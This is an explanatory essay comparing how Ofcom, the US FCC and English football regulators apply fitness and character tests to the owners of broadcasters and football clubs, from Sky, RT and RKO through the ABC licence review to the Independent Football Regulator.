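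The make-up of the board was a better reason to clear Sky than its compliance record. A broadcaster can obey the rules on swearing and advertising under a chairman who does not investigate signs of crime, and that was the failing Ofcom had identified in Murdoch. Even so, he had been chief executive or chairman of Sky for most of those years, and Ofcom had no evidence that Sky had any part in the newspapers' wrongdoing. (Sky had admitted hacking emails in two unrelated cases, which Ofcom was considering separately.)

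Eleanor Steyn, a media lawyer who had worked at Ofcom, was not surprised by the outcome but found it notable that Ofcom had said so much about James Murdoch himself. Ofcom had no power to declare him unfit and left Sky's board and shareholders to decide whether he should remain a director. He became chairman of Sky again in 2016.

Criminal cases over the hacking were still under way in 2012, but Ofcom ruled on the evidence it had. It removed some passages from the published decision to avoid prejudicing the trials, and promised to reconsider if the trials or the Leveson Inquiry produced anything important. Ruling early was fair to Sky, which might otherwise have spent years under suspicion, but it made the decision provisional. In 2017 Ofcom reported that no new material evidence directly concerning James or Rupert Murdoch had emerged, although civil lawsuits were continuing.

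### Fox's bid for the rest of Sky

News Corporation split in two in 2013, and its stake in Sky went to 21st Century Fox. In December 2016 Sky announced that Fox wanted to buy the 61% of Sky it did not own. James Murdoch was by then chief executive of Fox as well as chairman of Sky. A successful bid would have removed the outside shareholders, who had helped limit his family's influence.

The bid led to two separate reviews:

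| | Fitness test | Public-interest review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would Sky still be fit to hold its licences if Fox owned all of it? | Would the UK still have enough independent media owners, and were the companies committed to broadcasting standards? |
| Who decided | Ofcom | The Culture Secretary, after advice from Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority |
| Main remedy | Revoking licences | Blocking the merger or imposing conditions |
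| Result | Sky would remain fit | The merger would harm media plurality unless Sky News went to another owner |

The media plurality review concerned how many owners control the news, so a person of perfect character could fail it by owning too much of the news. The threshold for a full investigation was also lower. Ofcom's chief executive, White (2017), wrote in *Proposed merger of 21st Century Fox, Inc and Sky plc* that the minister needed only a reasonable belief that the merger might be harmful. On 29 June 2017 Ofcom both found that Sky would remain fit and advised that the plurality concern might justify a full investigation. By June 2018 the minister was proposing to accept a sale of Sky News to Disney as the remedy.

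### The allegations at Fox News

Fox also owned Fox News, the American news channel. Women alleged that they had been told their careers depended on sexual relationships with senior executives, and employees accused a manager of racist abuse. Fox dismissed the channel's chief executive, Roger Ailes, in July 2016 and accepted that he had committed misconduct against several women. It dismissed the channel's best-known presenter, Bill O'Reilly, in April 2017. Both men denied the allegations against them.

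Ofcom's *Decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* (2017) described a grave failure of corporate governance at Fox News. Ofcom left the American courts to decide whether the individual claims were true. Its judgement of Sky depended on whether Fox's leaders had known about the misconduct and whether the public could trust them to deal with such failures in future.

Fox told Ofcom that no executive director had known of any harassment allegations at Fox News before July 2016. A false answer could have led to a fine or imprisonment. Fox added that Rupert Murdoch remembered Ailes briefing him about a 2004 case against O'Reilly, but not when the briefing took place. Ofcom thought it reasonable for Murdoch to have left that case to Ailes, as long as he did not know that Ailes was himself engaged in misconduct.

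Ofcom was more critical of what Fox did later. Fox renewed O'Reilly's contract in February 2017 although it knew of several settlements with women who had accused him. Some board members had counted it in his favour that he settled the cases personally, which they thought showed some responsibility. Personal payments can also keep a company from learning of accusations, as they may have done at Wynn Resorts. Ofcom believed that bad publicity and lost advertising were a major factor in Fox's response to the allegations against O'Reilly.

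Ofcom nevertheless relied on controls that Fox had introduced in 2012, after the phone hacking, and on James and Lachlan Murdoch's personal assurances. Since 2012, Fox had required managers to report any claim affecting the integrity of the business to its general counsel within 24 hours, but the first sexual harassment case did not reach him until July 2016.

Ofcom originally wrote that almost all the alleged misconduct dated from before 2012. It changed the wording after Avaaz, a campaign group, pointed to allegations of later misconduct. Ofcom said that it had already known about these allegations, and that nobody had made them until July 2016, so they did not count against Fox. That answers the charge that Fox's leaders ignored complaints, but it is weak support for the new controls, because a rule about passing complaints upwards does little good if staff are afraid to complain.

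### How high is the threshold?

Ofcom finds a broadcaster unfit only if the company has a consistently poor record of following broadcasting rules, or has committed misconduct elsewhere so egregious that it raises fundamental questions about its integrity. Ofcom gave the example of Owen Oyston, who lost four radio licences after his conviction for rape. The threshold is high because revoking a licence takes channels away from viewers and restricts free speech.

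Ofcom found the broadcasting records of Fox and Sky acceptable. Over five years it recorded 13 breaches against Fox, which had 14 licensed services, and 16 against Sky, which had 54 licences. Fox's rate per licence was about three times Sky's, although this comparison is rough because some licences cover high-definition or delayed versions of the same channel. None of the breaches was serious enough for a penalty. Fox News also lacked adequate procedures for following UK rules until May 2017, when it introduced them after Ofcom complained.

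Avaaz challenged the decision in the High Court. It argued that free speech also gave the public an interest in accurate and impartial news, and that a finding against Sky before the takeover would have stopped the deal rather than taken Sky off the air. The judge, Supperstone (2018), rejected the claim in *R (on the application of Avaaz Foundation) v The Office of Communications*. He held that Parliament had not set the threshold, so Ofcom could set it within reason, and that the right to free expression required a high one. He also held that if Fox's control would make Sky unfit, Ofcom would logically have to revoke Fox's existing licences too.

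Avaaz's second argument points to a weakness in the law. The PRA can object to a bank's buyer and leave the bank open under its present owners. Ofcom has no equivalent power under its fitness test, so even when it assesses a takeover in advance, it has to treat a finding against the buyer as a reason to close channels. A regulator whose only sanction is closure will naturally tolerate more doubt about an owner.

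### RT and the channels that lost their licences

Ofcom revoked the UK licences of the Russian state-funded news channel RT on 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The licensee, ANO TV Novosti, had breached the Broadcasting Code 15 times between 2012 and 2017, and a further seven breaches of the impartiality rules in 2018 led to a £200,000 fine. Ofcom had found no breaches since then, but it had 29 unfinished investigations into RT's coverage of the war.

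RT had told Ofcom that the Russian state had no control over its editorial decisions. In its *Notice of a decision under section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* (2022), Ofcom did not need to disprove this, because it relied on RT's dependence on state money and on a new Russian law that threatened up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false" information about the armed forces. A channel bound by that law could hardly report the war impartially, as its UK licence required.

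Ofcom had previously avoided treating the conduct of a broadcaster's government as decisive, because many state-funded channels might then fail the test. Football regulators have a similar problem with state-backed buyers. Ofcom justified an exception by pointing out that no other licensee depended on a state whose leader the UK had sanctioned for launching a war of aggression. *Exceptional state conduct calls for exceptional Ofcom legal action*, a law firm commentary from smb.london, calls this use of the test unprecedented.

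Ofcom also treated doubt differently in the two cases. With Sky, it looked for a reasonable basis to conclude that the company was unfit, and did not find one in the unresolved questions about what James Murdoch knew. With RT, it revoked the licences because it could not be satisfied that RT was fit, and it counted the unfinished investigations against the broadcaster. The approach to RT is closer to the wording of the Acts. Ofcom had some reason to treat the two differently, since RT's difficulty with impartiality was already on record and the Russian law applied to its future broadcasts.

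Ofcom also moved much faster against RT, reaching its decision ten days after the first notice, compared with about 14 months for its 2012 decision on Sky. RT protested that it had too little time and no access to British lawyers, and called Ofcom "a tool of the government", according to the BBC's *Russia Today*. Ofcom later found breaches in all 29 investigations. Those findings support its prediction, though by then Ofcom's reputation already depended on the prediction being right.

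EU sanctions had taken RT off the air in the UK before Ofcom revoked its licence, and Ofcom took this into account in judging the effect on free speech. In November 2026 Ofcom revoked the licence for Lualua TV, an Arabic-language channel aimed mainly at Bahrain, which was also not in use for British television. The channel had livestreamed a 45-minute speech in which the leader of Yemen's Houthi rebels praised the October 7 attacks, according to The National's *Arabic broadcaster stripped of UK licence over Houthi leader's speech* (2026). Ofcom found that the speech contained hate speech against Jewish people and that the licensee, Shells for Media Productions, was not fit and proper.

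The company's dealings with Ofcom also counted against it. Ibell (2026), in *Ofcom cancels Arabic news channel's licence after Houthi leader livestream*, reported that an on-screen banner cursing Jews, visible in the full livestream, had been removed or obscured in the first recording the company supplied. Ibell could not reach the company for comment.

Ofcom can fine broadcasters for breaking its rules and let them keep their licences. In 2026 it fined the religious broadcaster Loveworld £200,000 and warned that another breach could put its licence at risk (Ofcom, *Decision*, 2026). It can also revoke a licence without judging anyone's character. That year it revoked the licences for MATV, a channel for the Indian diaspora, because the company holding them did not control the programmes, according to Deccan Herald's *UK Broadcast Licences Revoked*. MATV called the decision politically motivated.

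Revoking an unused licence is much easier to justify than closing Sky, because it takes nothing off viewers' screens. It also achieves less. The Jewish Chronicle's *Television channel which JC exposed for praising October 7 has licence revoked* points out that Lualua can still stream to British audiences, because the Broadcasting Code does not cover online-only channels.

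## Why did the FCC narrow its character test for broadcasters?

Ofcom was willing to consider misconduct at the Murdochs' newspapers when it judged Sky. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations in the United States, used to consider an even wider range of misconduct. Since 1986 it has mostly ignored wrongdoing outside broadcasting unless a court or another agency has ruled on it.

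Section 308(b) of the Communications Act lets the FCC ask applicants for facts about their "character", as well as their citizenship, finances and technical ability. For decades the FCC had no written policy on what "character" meant.

### What counted as bad character

Ralph Brown, in *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, a law review article from the late 1950s, describes how broad the FCC's inquiry into character had become. In one case, a federal court allowed the FCC to hold a cooking-oil business against a station's prospective buyers. The authorities had condemned some of the firm's products, and it had accepted an order against false advertising. The buyers had also misrepresented these matters to the FCC. The judge thought "character" covered a person's integrity and temperament, and even sportsmanship and altruism.

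In 1951 the FCC announced that it would consider violations of federal, state and local laws, even if no court had yet found one. Its rulings show how hard this was to do consistently. J. S. Love Jr., a hotel owner in Mississippi, openly ignored the state's ban on alcohol, while the state collected a 10% tax on the illegal liquor. The FCC gave him a radio licence in 1947 because local people tolerated the trade. When his station later applied for a television licence, an FCC examiner counted the same conduct against him. The commissioners disagreed with the examiner but still awarded the licence to his rival, on other grounds.

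Rivals could apply for the same licence, so each had a reason to search the other's past. In a contest over a Denver television station, the FCC had to consider one participant's role in promoting cash draws for cinema audiences in the 1930s. Brown thought such charges were often far-fetched. He also criticised the FCC for asking about applicants' radical political associations.

He objected less to the requirement that broadcasters be honest with the FCC. The general manager of the station WOKO had repeatedly concealed that a CBS vice-president owned 24% of its shares. The majority shareholders didn't know about the concealment, and the FCC might well have accepted the vice-president as a shareholder if it had been told. It still refused to renew the licence, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1946, holding that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed".

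### RKO General

RKO General had television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York and at least 13 other stations. General Tire & Rubber owned all of RKO, and the same man chaired both companies. *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes how RKO lost one of its licences after a case lasting more than 15 years.

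The case began in 1965, when a competitor opposed the renewal of RKO's Los Angeles licence. It accused RKO of reciprocal trading, in which General Tire bought goods from suppliers expecting them to advertise on RKO's stations. Other rivals then challenged the Boston licence, and the FCC made the Los Angeles and New York renewals depend on the Boston case. In 1974 an administrative law judge, who hears cases for the agency, found that the reciprocal trading had happened but decided that RKO should keep the Boston licence.

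In December 1975 one of the Boston rivals made the more serious allegation that General Tire had bribed officials and kept secret accounts, and that both it and RKO had hidden this. In January 1976 RKO told the FCC that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, was already investigating General Tire. Under a settlement with the SEC in May 1976, the company had to investigate itself. In its report, released in July 1977, it admitted bribery and fraud abroad and secret cash funds for political contributions at home.

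The FCC refused to renew all three television licences in June 1980. It relied on the reciprocal trading, RKO's false financial reports, and RKO's lack of candour during the Boston case. It also gave weight to General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting, although it agreed that this alone was not disqualifying.

The appeal judges rejected most of this reasoning. The reciprocal trading dated from the early 1960s, when its legality was unclear, and the FCC had earlier ruled that much the same conduct did not disqualify RKO. The judges doubted that the trading was a good guide to how RKO would behave in the 1980s. The financial reports were inaccurate, but RKO denied that it had falsified them deliberately, and the FCC had decided that question without a hearing.

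The court upheld only the finding on candour. FCC rules required applicants to report, within 30 days, any substantial change that might affect a pending decision. General Tire had told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings in February 1976, but RKO did not tell the FCC until 14 May. RKO argued that its statements had been technically correct, that nobody had been misled, and that its lawyers had advised it not to mention the SEC's investigation. The judges rejected these defences. They held that a licence applicant must volunteer the facts the regulator needs, unlike a defendant in a lawsuit, who may leave the other side to find the evidence.

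The FCC had not held a hearing on candour either, and admitted it would normally have needed one. The judges excused the lack of a hearing because RKO's own documents proved the omissions, and because RKO knew its candour was in question and had been able to respond. They said such cases should be rare.

RKO therefore lost its Boston licence, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene (*Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1982). The appeal judges sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC because RKO had not been evasive in those proceedings. The FCC had ordered a hearing on 13 other RKO stations but put it on hold during the appeal. At those hearings RKO could argue that a station's good programming outweighed the company's conduct in Boston. The FCC could still decide that a company that had behaved this way should not hold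 a licence anywhere.

Lack of candour is a practical ground for a regulator to refuse a licence because it is relatively easy to prove. The FCC could not easily prove what RKO's accountants had intended, but it could compare two sets of documents. However, the penalty may bear little relation to the underlying wrong. General Tire's bribery was far worse than a late disclosure, yet RKO lost the station because of the late disclosure. The judges also saw little justification for the FCC treating companies more leniently than individual owners, who could apparently lose a licence for much less than General Tire had done.

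### The 1986 policy

The FCC began reviewing its approach in 1981, the year of the RKO ruling. It had been weighing so many factors that its decisions were sometimes inconsistent, as the D.C. Circuit's *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) explains. Its 1986 policy statement limited the test to conduct that could show whether an applicant would obey the FCC's rules and tell it the truth. Breaches of the Communications Act and of the FCC's own rules and policies still counted. The FCC would normally consider only three other kinds of misconduct, and only after another body had ruled on them: fraudulent statements to government agencies, crimes of dishonesty, and breaches of competition law connected with broadcasting.

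The requirement for a ruling spared the FCC from trying cases that had nothing to do with broadcasting, and it left rivals with less misconduct to use against a broadcaster. The FCC allowed one exception, saying it might act before any ruling if the misconduct was bad enough "to shock the conscience".

General Tire would have fared much better under this policy. It had settled with the SEC through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, and the new policy did not consider civil consent decrees. But RKO's silence before the FCC would have counted against it just as much as before.

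Under the policy, the FCC did not consider crimes unconnected to the agency, including murder, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Congressman John Dingell soon pressed the FCC's chairman, Alfred Sikes, to reconsider. Sikes agreed that the standard was too low, writing that there was "no scarcity of law-abiding citizens" who wanted to be broadcasters.

In May 1990 the FCC made every felony conviction relevant, reasoning that someone who breaks serious laws may break broadcasting rules too. A felony does not automatically disqualify an owner. The FCC weighs how serious, recent, frequent and deliberate the misconduct was, whether the owner has tried to put it right, and how well the station has followed the rules.

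| Conduct | Before 1986 | 1986 policy | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the FCC or breaking its rules | Counted | Counted | Counts |
| Fraud on another government agency | Could count without a ruling | Counted after a ruling | Counts after a ruling |
| Felony unrelated to honesty or broadcasting | Could count | Normally ignored | Relevant after a conviction |
| Other unproven allegations | Could count | Ignored unless they shocked the conscience | Ignored unless they shock the conscience |

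### Waiting for a conviction

Michael Rice owned three companies with five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. In 1994 a court convicted him of 12 felonies involving the sexual abuse of five children. His companies argued that these crimes had nothing to do with radio. The FCC revoked the companies' licences, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2000. The court found it reasonable to think that a man who would break those laws would also break rules on honesty.

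The companies' own conduct had already provided better evidence of that. After Rice's arrest, they assured the FCC that he had "absolutely no managerial, policy, or consultative role" in the stations. The FCC found that he had continued to be extensively involved in running them and that the companies had lied about it. Their lawyers conceded in court that this would have been enough for them to lose the licences even without his convictions. The Rice case suggests that the Australian tribunal was sensible to refuse similar promises from Alan Bond's companies.

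The process was also slow. The FCC did not order a hearing until October 1995, almost five years after the arrest, and the appeal did not end until 2000. The agency could have acted sooner under its exception for shocking conduct, but it would then have had to judge the criminal charges itself.

Drawing the line at a conviction also produces odd results. In a 1996 case, the FCC renewed the licences of a company whose sole shareholder had been charged with possessing and showing child pornography. A state court had put him on probation without entering a judgment of guilt, so the FCC had no ruling to consider. Rice's companies complained that this was inconsistent. The judges replied that it was reasonable to draw a line at proven misconduct, whether or not it would also be reasonable to have no such line.

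With the narrower test, broadcasters can usually tell in advance what will put a licence at risk, but whether they will lose it after a conviction is still open to argument. According to the Broadcast Law Blog, the FCC sent several Alabama radio stations to a hearing because of their owner's felony ethics convictions, which arose from his time in the state legislature.

### The petition against Fox

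In July 2023 the Media and Democracy Project, a non-profit group, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of WTXF, Fox's television station in Philadelphia. The petition concerned claims that Fox News, a cable channel, had made about the 2020 presidential election. Dominion Voting Systems, which makes voting machines, had sued over those claims, and Fox had settled for $787 million. The petitioners accused Fox of knowingly spreading falsehoods and argued that the case showed that Rupert and Lachlan Murdoch lacked the character required of broadcasters. Their supporters included Preston Padden, once Rupert Murdoch's chief lobbyist in Washington (Connecticut Public, 2025).

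Fox replied that taking the station off the air would be "fundamentally incompatible with the First Amendment", which guarantees free speech (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Fox Corp. asks the FCC to dismiss a petition*, 2023). The FCC invited public comments and left the petition open for more than a year.

Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democratic chairwoman of the FCC, dismissed it on 16 January 2025, days before she left office. She also dismissed three complaints from the political right against ABC, CBS and NBC stations over their coverage of the 2024 election. TheWrap's *Outgoing FCC Chair Warns Agency Should Not Be 'President's Free Speech Police'* reports that she dismissed all four because they asked the FCC to penalise stations for behaviour, content or coverage that somebody disliked.

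The petitioners objected that their case rested on a court's findings, whereas the other three were complaints about editorial choices. This difference is real, but it probably would not have been enough under the FCC's policy, because a civil defamation ruling is not a felony conviction and does not concern fraud on a government agency or a breach of competition law. The petitioners would have needed the exception for conduct that shocks the conscience, and the FCC would have had to apply it to political speech.

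The older, broader test would have given them a better chance, although the First Amendment would still have been an obstacle. The narrower policy matters more where speech is not involved. For example, the FCC would normally ignore unproven allegations like those of harassment at Fox News, which Ofcom took into account.

The petitioners appealed to the full Commission in February 2025. They called the dismissal "politically manipulated" and said it was meant to make the rejection of the other complaints look impartial (Communications Daily, *Media and Democracy Project Appeals Dismissal of WTXF Petition*, 2025). Nine months later, Padden was still urging the FCC to respond (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

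### Licences and politics

Rosenworcel was worried about a danger older than the character policy. During the Watergate scandal, President Richard Nixon's White House took an interest in the licences of the Washington Post's television stations. A government can threaten not to renew a station's licence, and a vague standard makes that threat easier to carry out. The policies of 1986 and 1990 made the character test less vague, but the FCC must also decide whether a station serves the "public interest", which can mean almost anything.

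Brendan Carr, whom President Donald Trump appointed as chairman in January 2025, has relied on that broader standard. He reopened the complaint against CBS about the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. In letters to three members of Congress, Carr (2025) denied favouring Fox. He pointed out that his predecessor had sought public comments on the Fox petition but had dismissed the CBS complaint without seeking any, and said he was now "treating like cases alike". He also accused Democrats of using the agency against their opponents, for example by failing to process hundreds of routine renewals for the broadcaster Sinclair.

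Carr was right that the FCC had treated the two petitions differently. But seeking comments on the CBS petition made their treatment equal only at that stage, and the Fox petitioners were still waiting for an answer to their appeal.

Mergers give the FCC another way to influence companies. Verizon, Paramount, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T agreed to drop diversity programmes to get deals approved, according to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026). Carr regards such programmes as discrimination. A company that wants to complete its merger quickly has little reason to contest such a condition, so a court may never decide whether the FCC was entitled to ask for it.

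### The review of ABC's licences

On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered eight ABC stations to apply within a month to renew their licences, none of which was due to expire before October 2028. The FCC said it was investigating whether Disney, ABC's owner, had discriminated unlawfully, and that its rules allow it to require early renewal applications when an investigation calls for them. Carr said there was evidence that Disney had categorised employees by race and gender.

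The order came a day after Trump and his wife publicly urged ABC to dismiss Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host whose joke had offended the president. ABC said it was the FCC's first demand for an early renewal in more than 50 years. ABC had already given the investigators over 11,000 pages of documents without hearing a complaint, according to TV Tech's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*. Carr, however, accused Disney of stalling on the agency's requests.

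The FCC followed the order with a public notice on broadcasters' public-interest duties, including a ban on distorting the news. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Commission, replied that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests". Curt LeGeyt, head of the National Association of Broadcasters, said the review created uncertainty for all broadcasters (Advanced Television, *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent*, 2026). David Bozell of the conservative Media Research Center wanted the FCC to go further, and petitioned it to refuse to renew ABC's station licences (Jacobson, *Bozell Seeks FCC Refusal To Renew ABC Station Licenses*, 2026).

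Carr's strongest argument, which he made in an interview, is that broadcasters owe the public something in return for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars (WTOP News, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, 2026). A regulator may also investigate discrimination at a company the president dislikes. But Carr made it harder to believe that the review was only about hiring when he said he was sure that ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by Trump in July would come up in the renewal proceedings (Bleeding Cool, *Disney/ABC Skipping Trump Speech Will Impact FCC License Review*, 2026).

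Disney and ABC sued in August over the FCC's order to review ABC's licences early. On 25 November Loren AliKhan, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the FCC to stop the review while the case continues. She found that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC was retaliating against it for protected speech. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had "taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders" (Ace 2026, *Federal Judge Blocks FCC's Order to Review Disney-Owned ABC Licenses Early*). The FCC said the ruling was wrong on the facts and the law.

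ABC had not lost a licence when AliKhan ruled, but she held that the proceedings alone could frighten a broadcaster of ordinary firmness into silence, because the possible penalty was so severe. RKO spent more than 15 years defending its licences, which supports her view. Proceedings could also frighten an AI company into silence if it could not operate without a licence.

Her ruling is preliminary, so ABC still has to win its case. AliKhan refused to forbid the FCC from pressuring ABC in other ways, because ABC had not specified what that pressure might be (Mohan, 2026, *Federal Judge Temporarily Halts FCC Move To Target Disney's Local ABC Broadcast*). The FCC can still enforce the law against the stations for reasons other than their speech, and their ordinary renewals start coming due in 2028.

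## Can a test screen out owners who answer to a state?

In the ABC case, a broadcaster accused its own government of using licences to control it. English football regulators worry more about foreign governments, because some club buyers work for them or are close to them. Until 2026 the Premier League, England's top division, dealt with such buyers mainly by checking them against a list.

The league is a private company, and its owners' and directors' test is part of its own rulebook. The test applies to directors and to anyone who controls a club. They fail if a "disqualifying event" applies to them, such as bankruptcy, an unspent conviction for dishonesty, a role in two football insolvencies, a ban by another sport or profession, or lying to the league. The league's board also has some discretion to disqualify someone for conduct abroad that would be a crime in the UK, even without a conviction.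 Otherwise, a buyer with no disqualifying events will pass.

With a list, buyers can predict the result, and the league doesn't have to defend an opinion about anyone's character. The FCC narrowed its character test partly for the same reasons. But a court or another authority has already ruled on most events on a list.

### Two owners' tests that found nothing

Thaksin Shinawatra, a former prime minister of Thailand, bought Manchester City in 2007, a year after the army overthrew him. Thai prosecutors had charged him with corruption over a land deal. He denied wrongdoing and called the case political. He passed the Premier League's fit-and-proper test because he had no conviction. In October 2008 a Thai court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to two years in prison, but by then he had sold the club to the Abu Dhabi United Group.

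The league had a reasonable case for approving him. Authorities installed by a military government had brought the charges, and if charges alone were disqualifying, any regime could stop an exiled opponent from buying a club. But relying on convictions also leaves the decision to foreign courts, and nobody in England would have examined the evidence under either rule. A year later, the league would have had to disqualify him on the verdict of a court whose independence he disputed.

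Portsmouth had four owners in the 2009–10 season. Alexandre Gaydamak sold the club to Sulaiman al-Fahim, a businessman from Dubai, in August 2009. Within weeks most of the shares had passed to Ali al-Faraj, a Saudi investor. Balram Chainrai, who had lent the club money, took control in February 2010. Later that month Portsmouth became the first Premier League club to enter administration, a form of insolvency.

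Portsmouth's main problem was that it ran out of money. An owner with a spotless record can still be unable to pay the players, and a past bankruptcy is a poor guide to whether an owner can pay them. Asking each buyer for a budget and proof of funds would have been more useful, and the league later did more of this.

### Newcastle and the Saudi fund

In 2020 a group led by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) tried to buy Newcastle United, with the fund to hold 80% of the club. The fund's chairman is Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and the country's effective ruler. The Premier League thought the Saudi state would control the club and should therefore take the test itself. The buyers disagreed and withdrew, and a legal dispute followed.

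The parties settled on 7 October 2021, and the sale went through the same day. The Premier League said it had received "legally binding assurances" that the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia would not control the club, but it did not publish them. Its chief executive, Richard Masters, said afterwards that the league could remove the owners if the state took control.

But less than two years later, lawyers for the fund and its governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, told an American court that the fund was a "sovereign instrumentality" of Saudi Arabia and that al-Rumayyan, who was also Newcastle's chairman, was a sitting minister. The fund was backing LIV Golf, a new competition that was suing the PGA Tour, and the lawyers claimed sovereign immunity when the Tour sought documents and testimony from the fund and al-Rumayyan. A judge rejected the claim because the dispute concerned the fund's commercial activities,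 and the two sides ended the lawsuit in 2023.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Under US law, a state's instrumentality can be a separate legal body that the state owns, and a state can own a fund without running every company the fund invests in. But the claim made the assurances harder to rely on. If a serving minister chairs the club, it is unclear what it would mean for the state to stay out of its affairs, since he might know what his government wanted for Newcastle without ever receiving an instruction.

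### Why a list cannot identify who gives the orders

A list of disqualifying events covers one person's past, but control is a relationship between people that can change after the sale and may leave no documents. The Stardust's licensed chairman had a clean record, so a longer list would not have exposed organised crime's control of the casino. To find out who controls an owner, a regulator has to ask who supplied the money, who can dismiss the directors and whose advice they never reject.

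An assurance of non-interference does not settle these questions either, and it may be false, as the one from Michael Rice's radio companies was. The league has no power to search a ministry or question a foreign official, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a lawsuit or someone at the club. If it ever had proof, the assurances would let it act on the broken promise without having to show that a disqualifying event had occurred.

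The league was also badly placed to judge, because the 20 clubs that own it have a financial interest in who may buy a club. They do not vote on each buyer, but they do vote on the league's rules, and a change needs 14 votes. An owner who may want to sell one day has a reason to oppose a rule excluding states, since it would remove some of the richest bidders. The same owner may also want to keep a rich competitor out. Within weeks of the Newcastle sale, the clubs voted for a temporary ban on sponsorship deals with companies linked to a club's owners. Such a ban limits how much a state-backed owner can put into a club, but it is aimed at competition on the pitch and has little to do with who is fit to own a club.

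### Human rights join the list

In March 2023 the league made human-rights abuses a disqualifying event and lowered the shareholding at which it presumes control from 30% to 25%. Its definition of an abuse draws on the UK's human-rights sanctions regulations, which cover torture, slavery and violations of the right to life, but not, for example, jailing critics after an unfair trial.

This did extend the test, but it still applied only to people whom the league treated as directors or controllers. Once the league had accepted that the Saudi state did not control Newcastle, it had no reason to apply the new rule to the state's rulers. The league would also find it difficult to declare a foreign leader responsible for torture if the British government had not done so.

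The list works best when a government has already judged the owner. The UK sanctioned Roman Abramovich, Chelsea's Russian owner, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the league then disqualified him as a director. He had already put the club up for sale, as Sports Illustrated's *England’s Soccer Regulator Has a Serious Warning for Man City* notes.

In Woodward (2023), *Call on UK government to prohibit and phase out state ownership*, the human-rights group FairSquare asked ministers to ban states and their proxies from buying clubs and to find ways of phasing out existing owners of this kind. It worried that abusive states use clubs to improve their image and that state money brings financial instability. A ban would spare a regulator from judging which governments are acceptable, but the regulator would still have to decide who counts as a proxy.

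### The new regulator's test

Parliament took a different approach in the *Football Governance Act 2025*, which created the Independent Football Regulator (IFR) to oversee 116 clubs in the top five men's divisions. The regulator has been able to act against existing owners since December 2025, and new owners have needed its approval since 5 May 2026, according to the law firm RPC's *The IFR*. The leagues can still run their own checks.

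Buyers must tell the IFR how they plan to run the club, what it will cost and where the money will come from. The IFR must approve an individual who is honest, financially sound and rich enough for the job, unless it has grounds to suspect that any of the person's wealth is connected to serious crime. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which makes sense because money is easy to disguise. The IFR must also publish its decisions. Portsmouth's buyers would have found this test much harder to pass than the league's old list.

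The IFR still works from a list, but it weighs the items instead of applying them automatically. On honesty and integrity, section 37 of the *Football Governance Act 2025* requires it to consider convictions, pending criminal cases, lawsuits, action by other regulators and UK sanctions. It must also consider whether someone has probably done something abroad that would be a serious offence in England. In a case like Thaksin's, it would have to look at the Thai evidence itself. The Act takes its list of serious offences from a law on organised crime, and that list is better suited to fraud or trafficking than to abuses by a government's security forces.

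The IFR can add matters to the list through its own rules, but it may not consider anything outside the list. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected the IFR to be stricter than the leagues had been, and noted that the draft rules would count a refusal to co-operate with a regulator against a buyer. Fair Game, which campaigns for better-run clubs, complained that the IFR had left out several safeguards the group had recommended (fcbusiness, *Independent Football Regulator’s New ODSE Recommendations Are A Missed Opportunity*).

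### Can it say no to a state?

The *Football Governance Act 2025* deals with hidden control much better than the league did. Only an individual or a registered society, a legal form that supporters' groups often use, can be an "owner", so a sovereign wealth fund cannot take the test in place of the people behind it. Anyone who exercises significant influence over the club counts as an owner, whatever shares they hold. Under Schedule 1, if one person may use voting rights only as another directs, the rights belong to the person giving the directions. This applies even to an unwritten understanding, as long as it has some stability.

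Under the examples in the government's guidance, *Meaning of 'Significant Influence or Control'*, someone may be an owner if the board always or almost always follows their recommendations because they fund the club, or if an employee speaks with the authority of the majority shareholder. None of the examples mentions a state, but on a plain reading of Schedule 1, a ruler who dominates a sovereign fund with more than 25% of a club would be an owner and would have to take the test personally.

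The regulator might then have little to hold against him. The Act forbids rules that would let the regulator decide a matter solely on a person's connection with a government. David Kogan, the IFR's chair, said the law did not let him block a buyer "just because it's a Norwegian sovereign fund" (The Straits Times, *Football regulator has ‘absolute power’ to force Man City owners to sell*). His example supports the restriction, since Norway's government poses little threat to an English club, but the restriction also protects buyers connected to much harsher governments. Ofcom, by contrast, could hold RT's dependence on the Russian state against the broadcaster.

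The inquiry into a buyer's wealth has a similar gap. New Jersey's investigators counted Pansy Ho's father's money against her. The IFR must ask whether wealth comes from serious crime, and a state's oil revenue normally does not. The regulator will learn that a government is paying, but that alone is not a reason to refuse the buyer.

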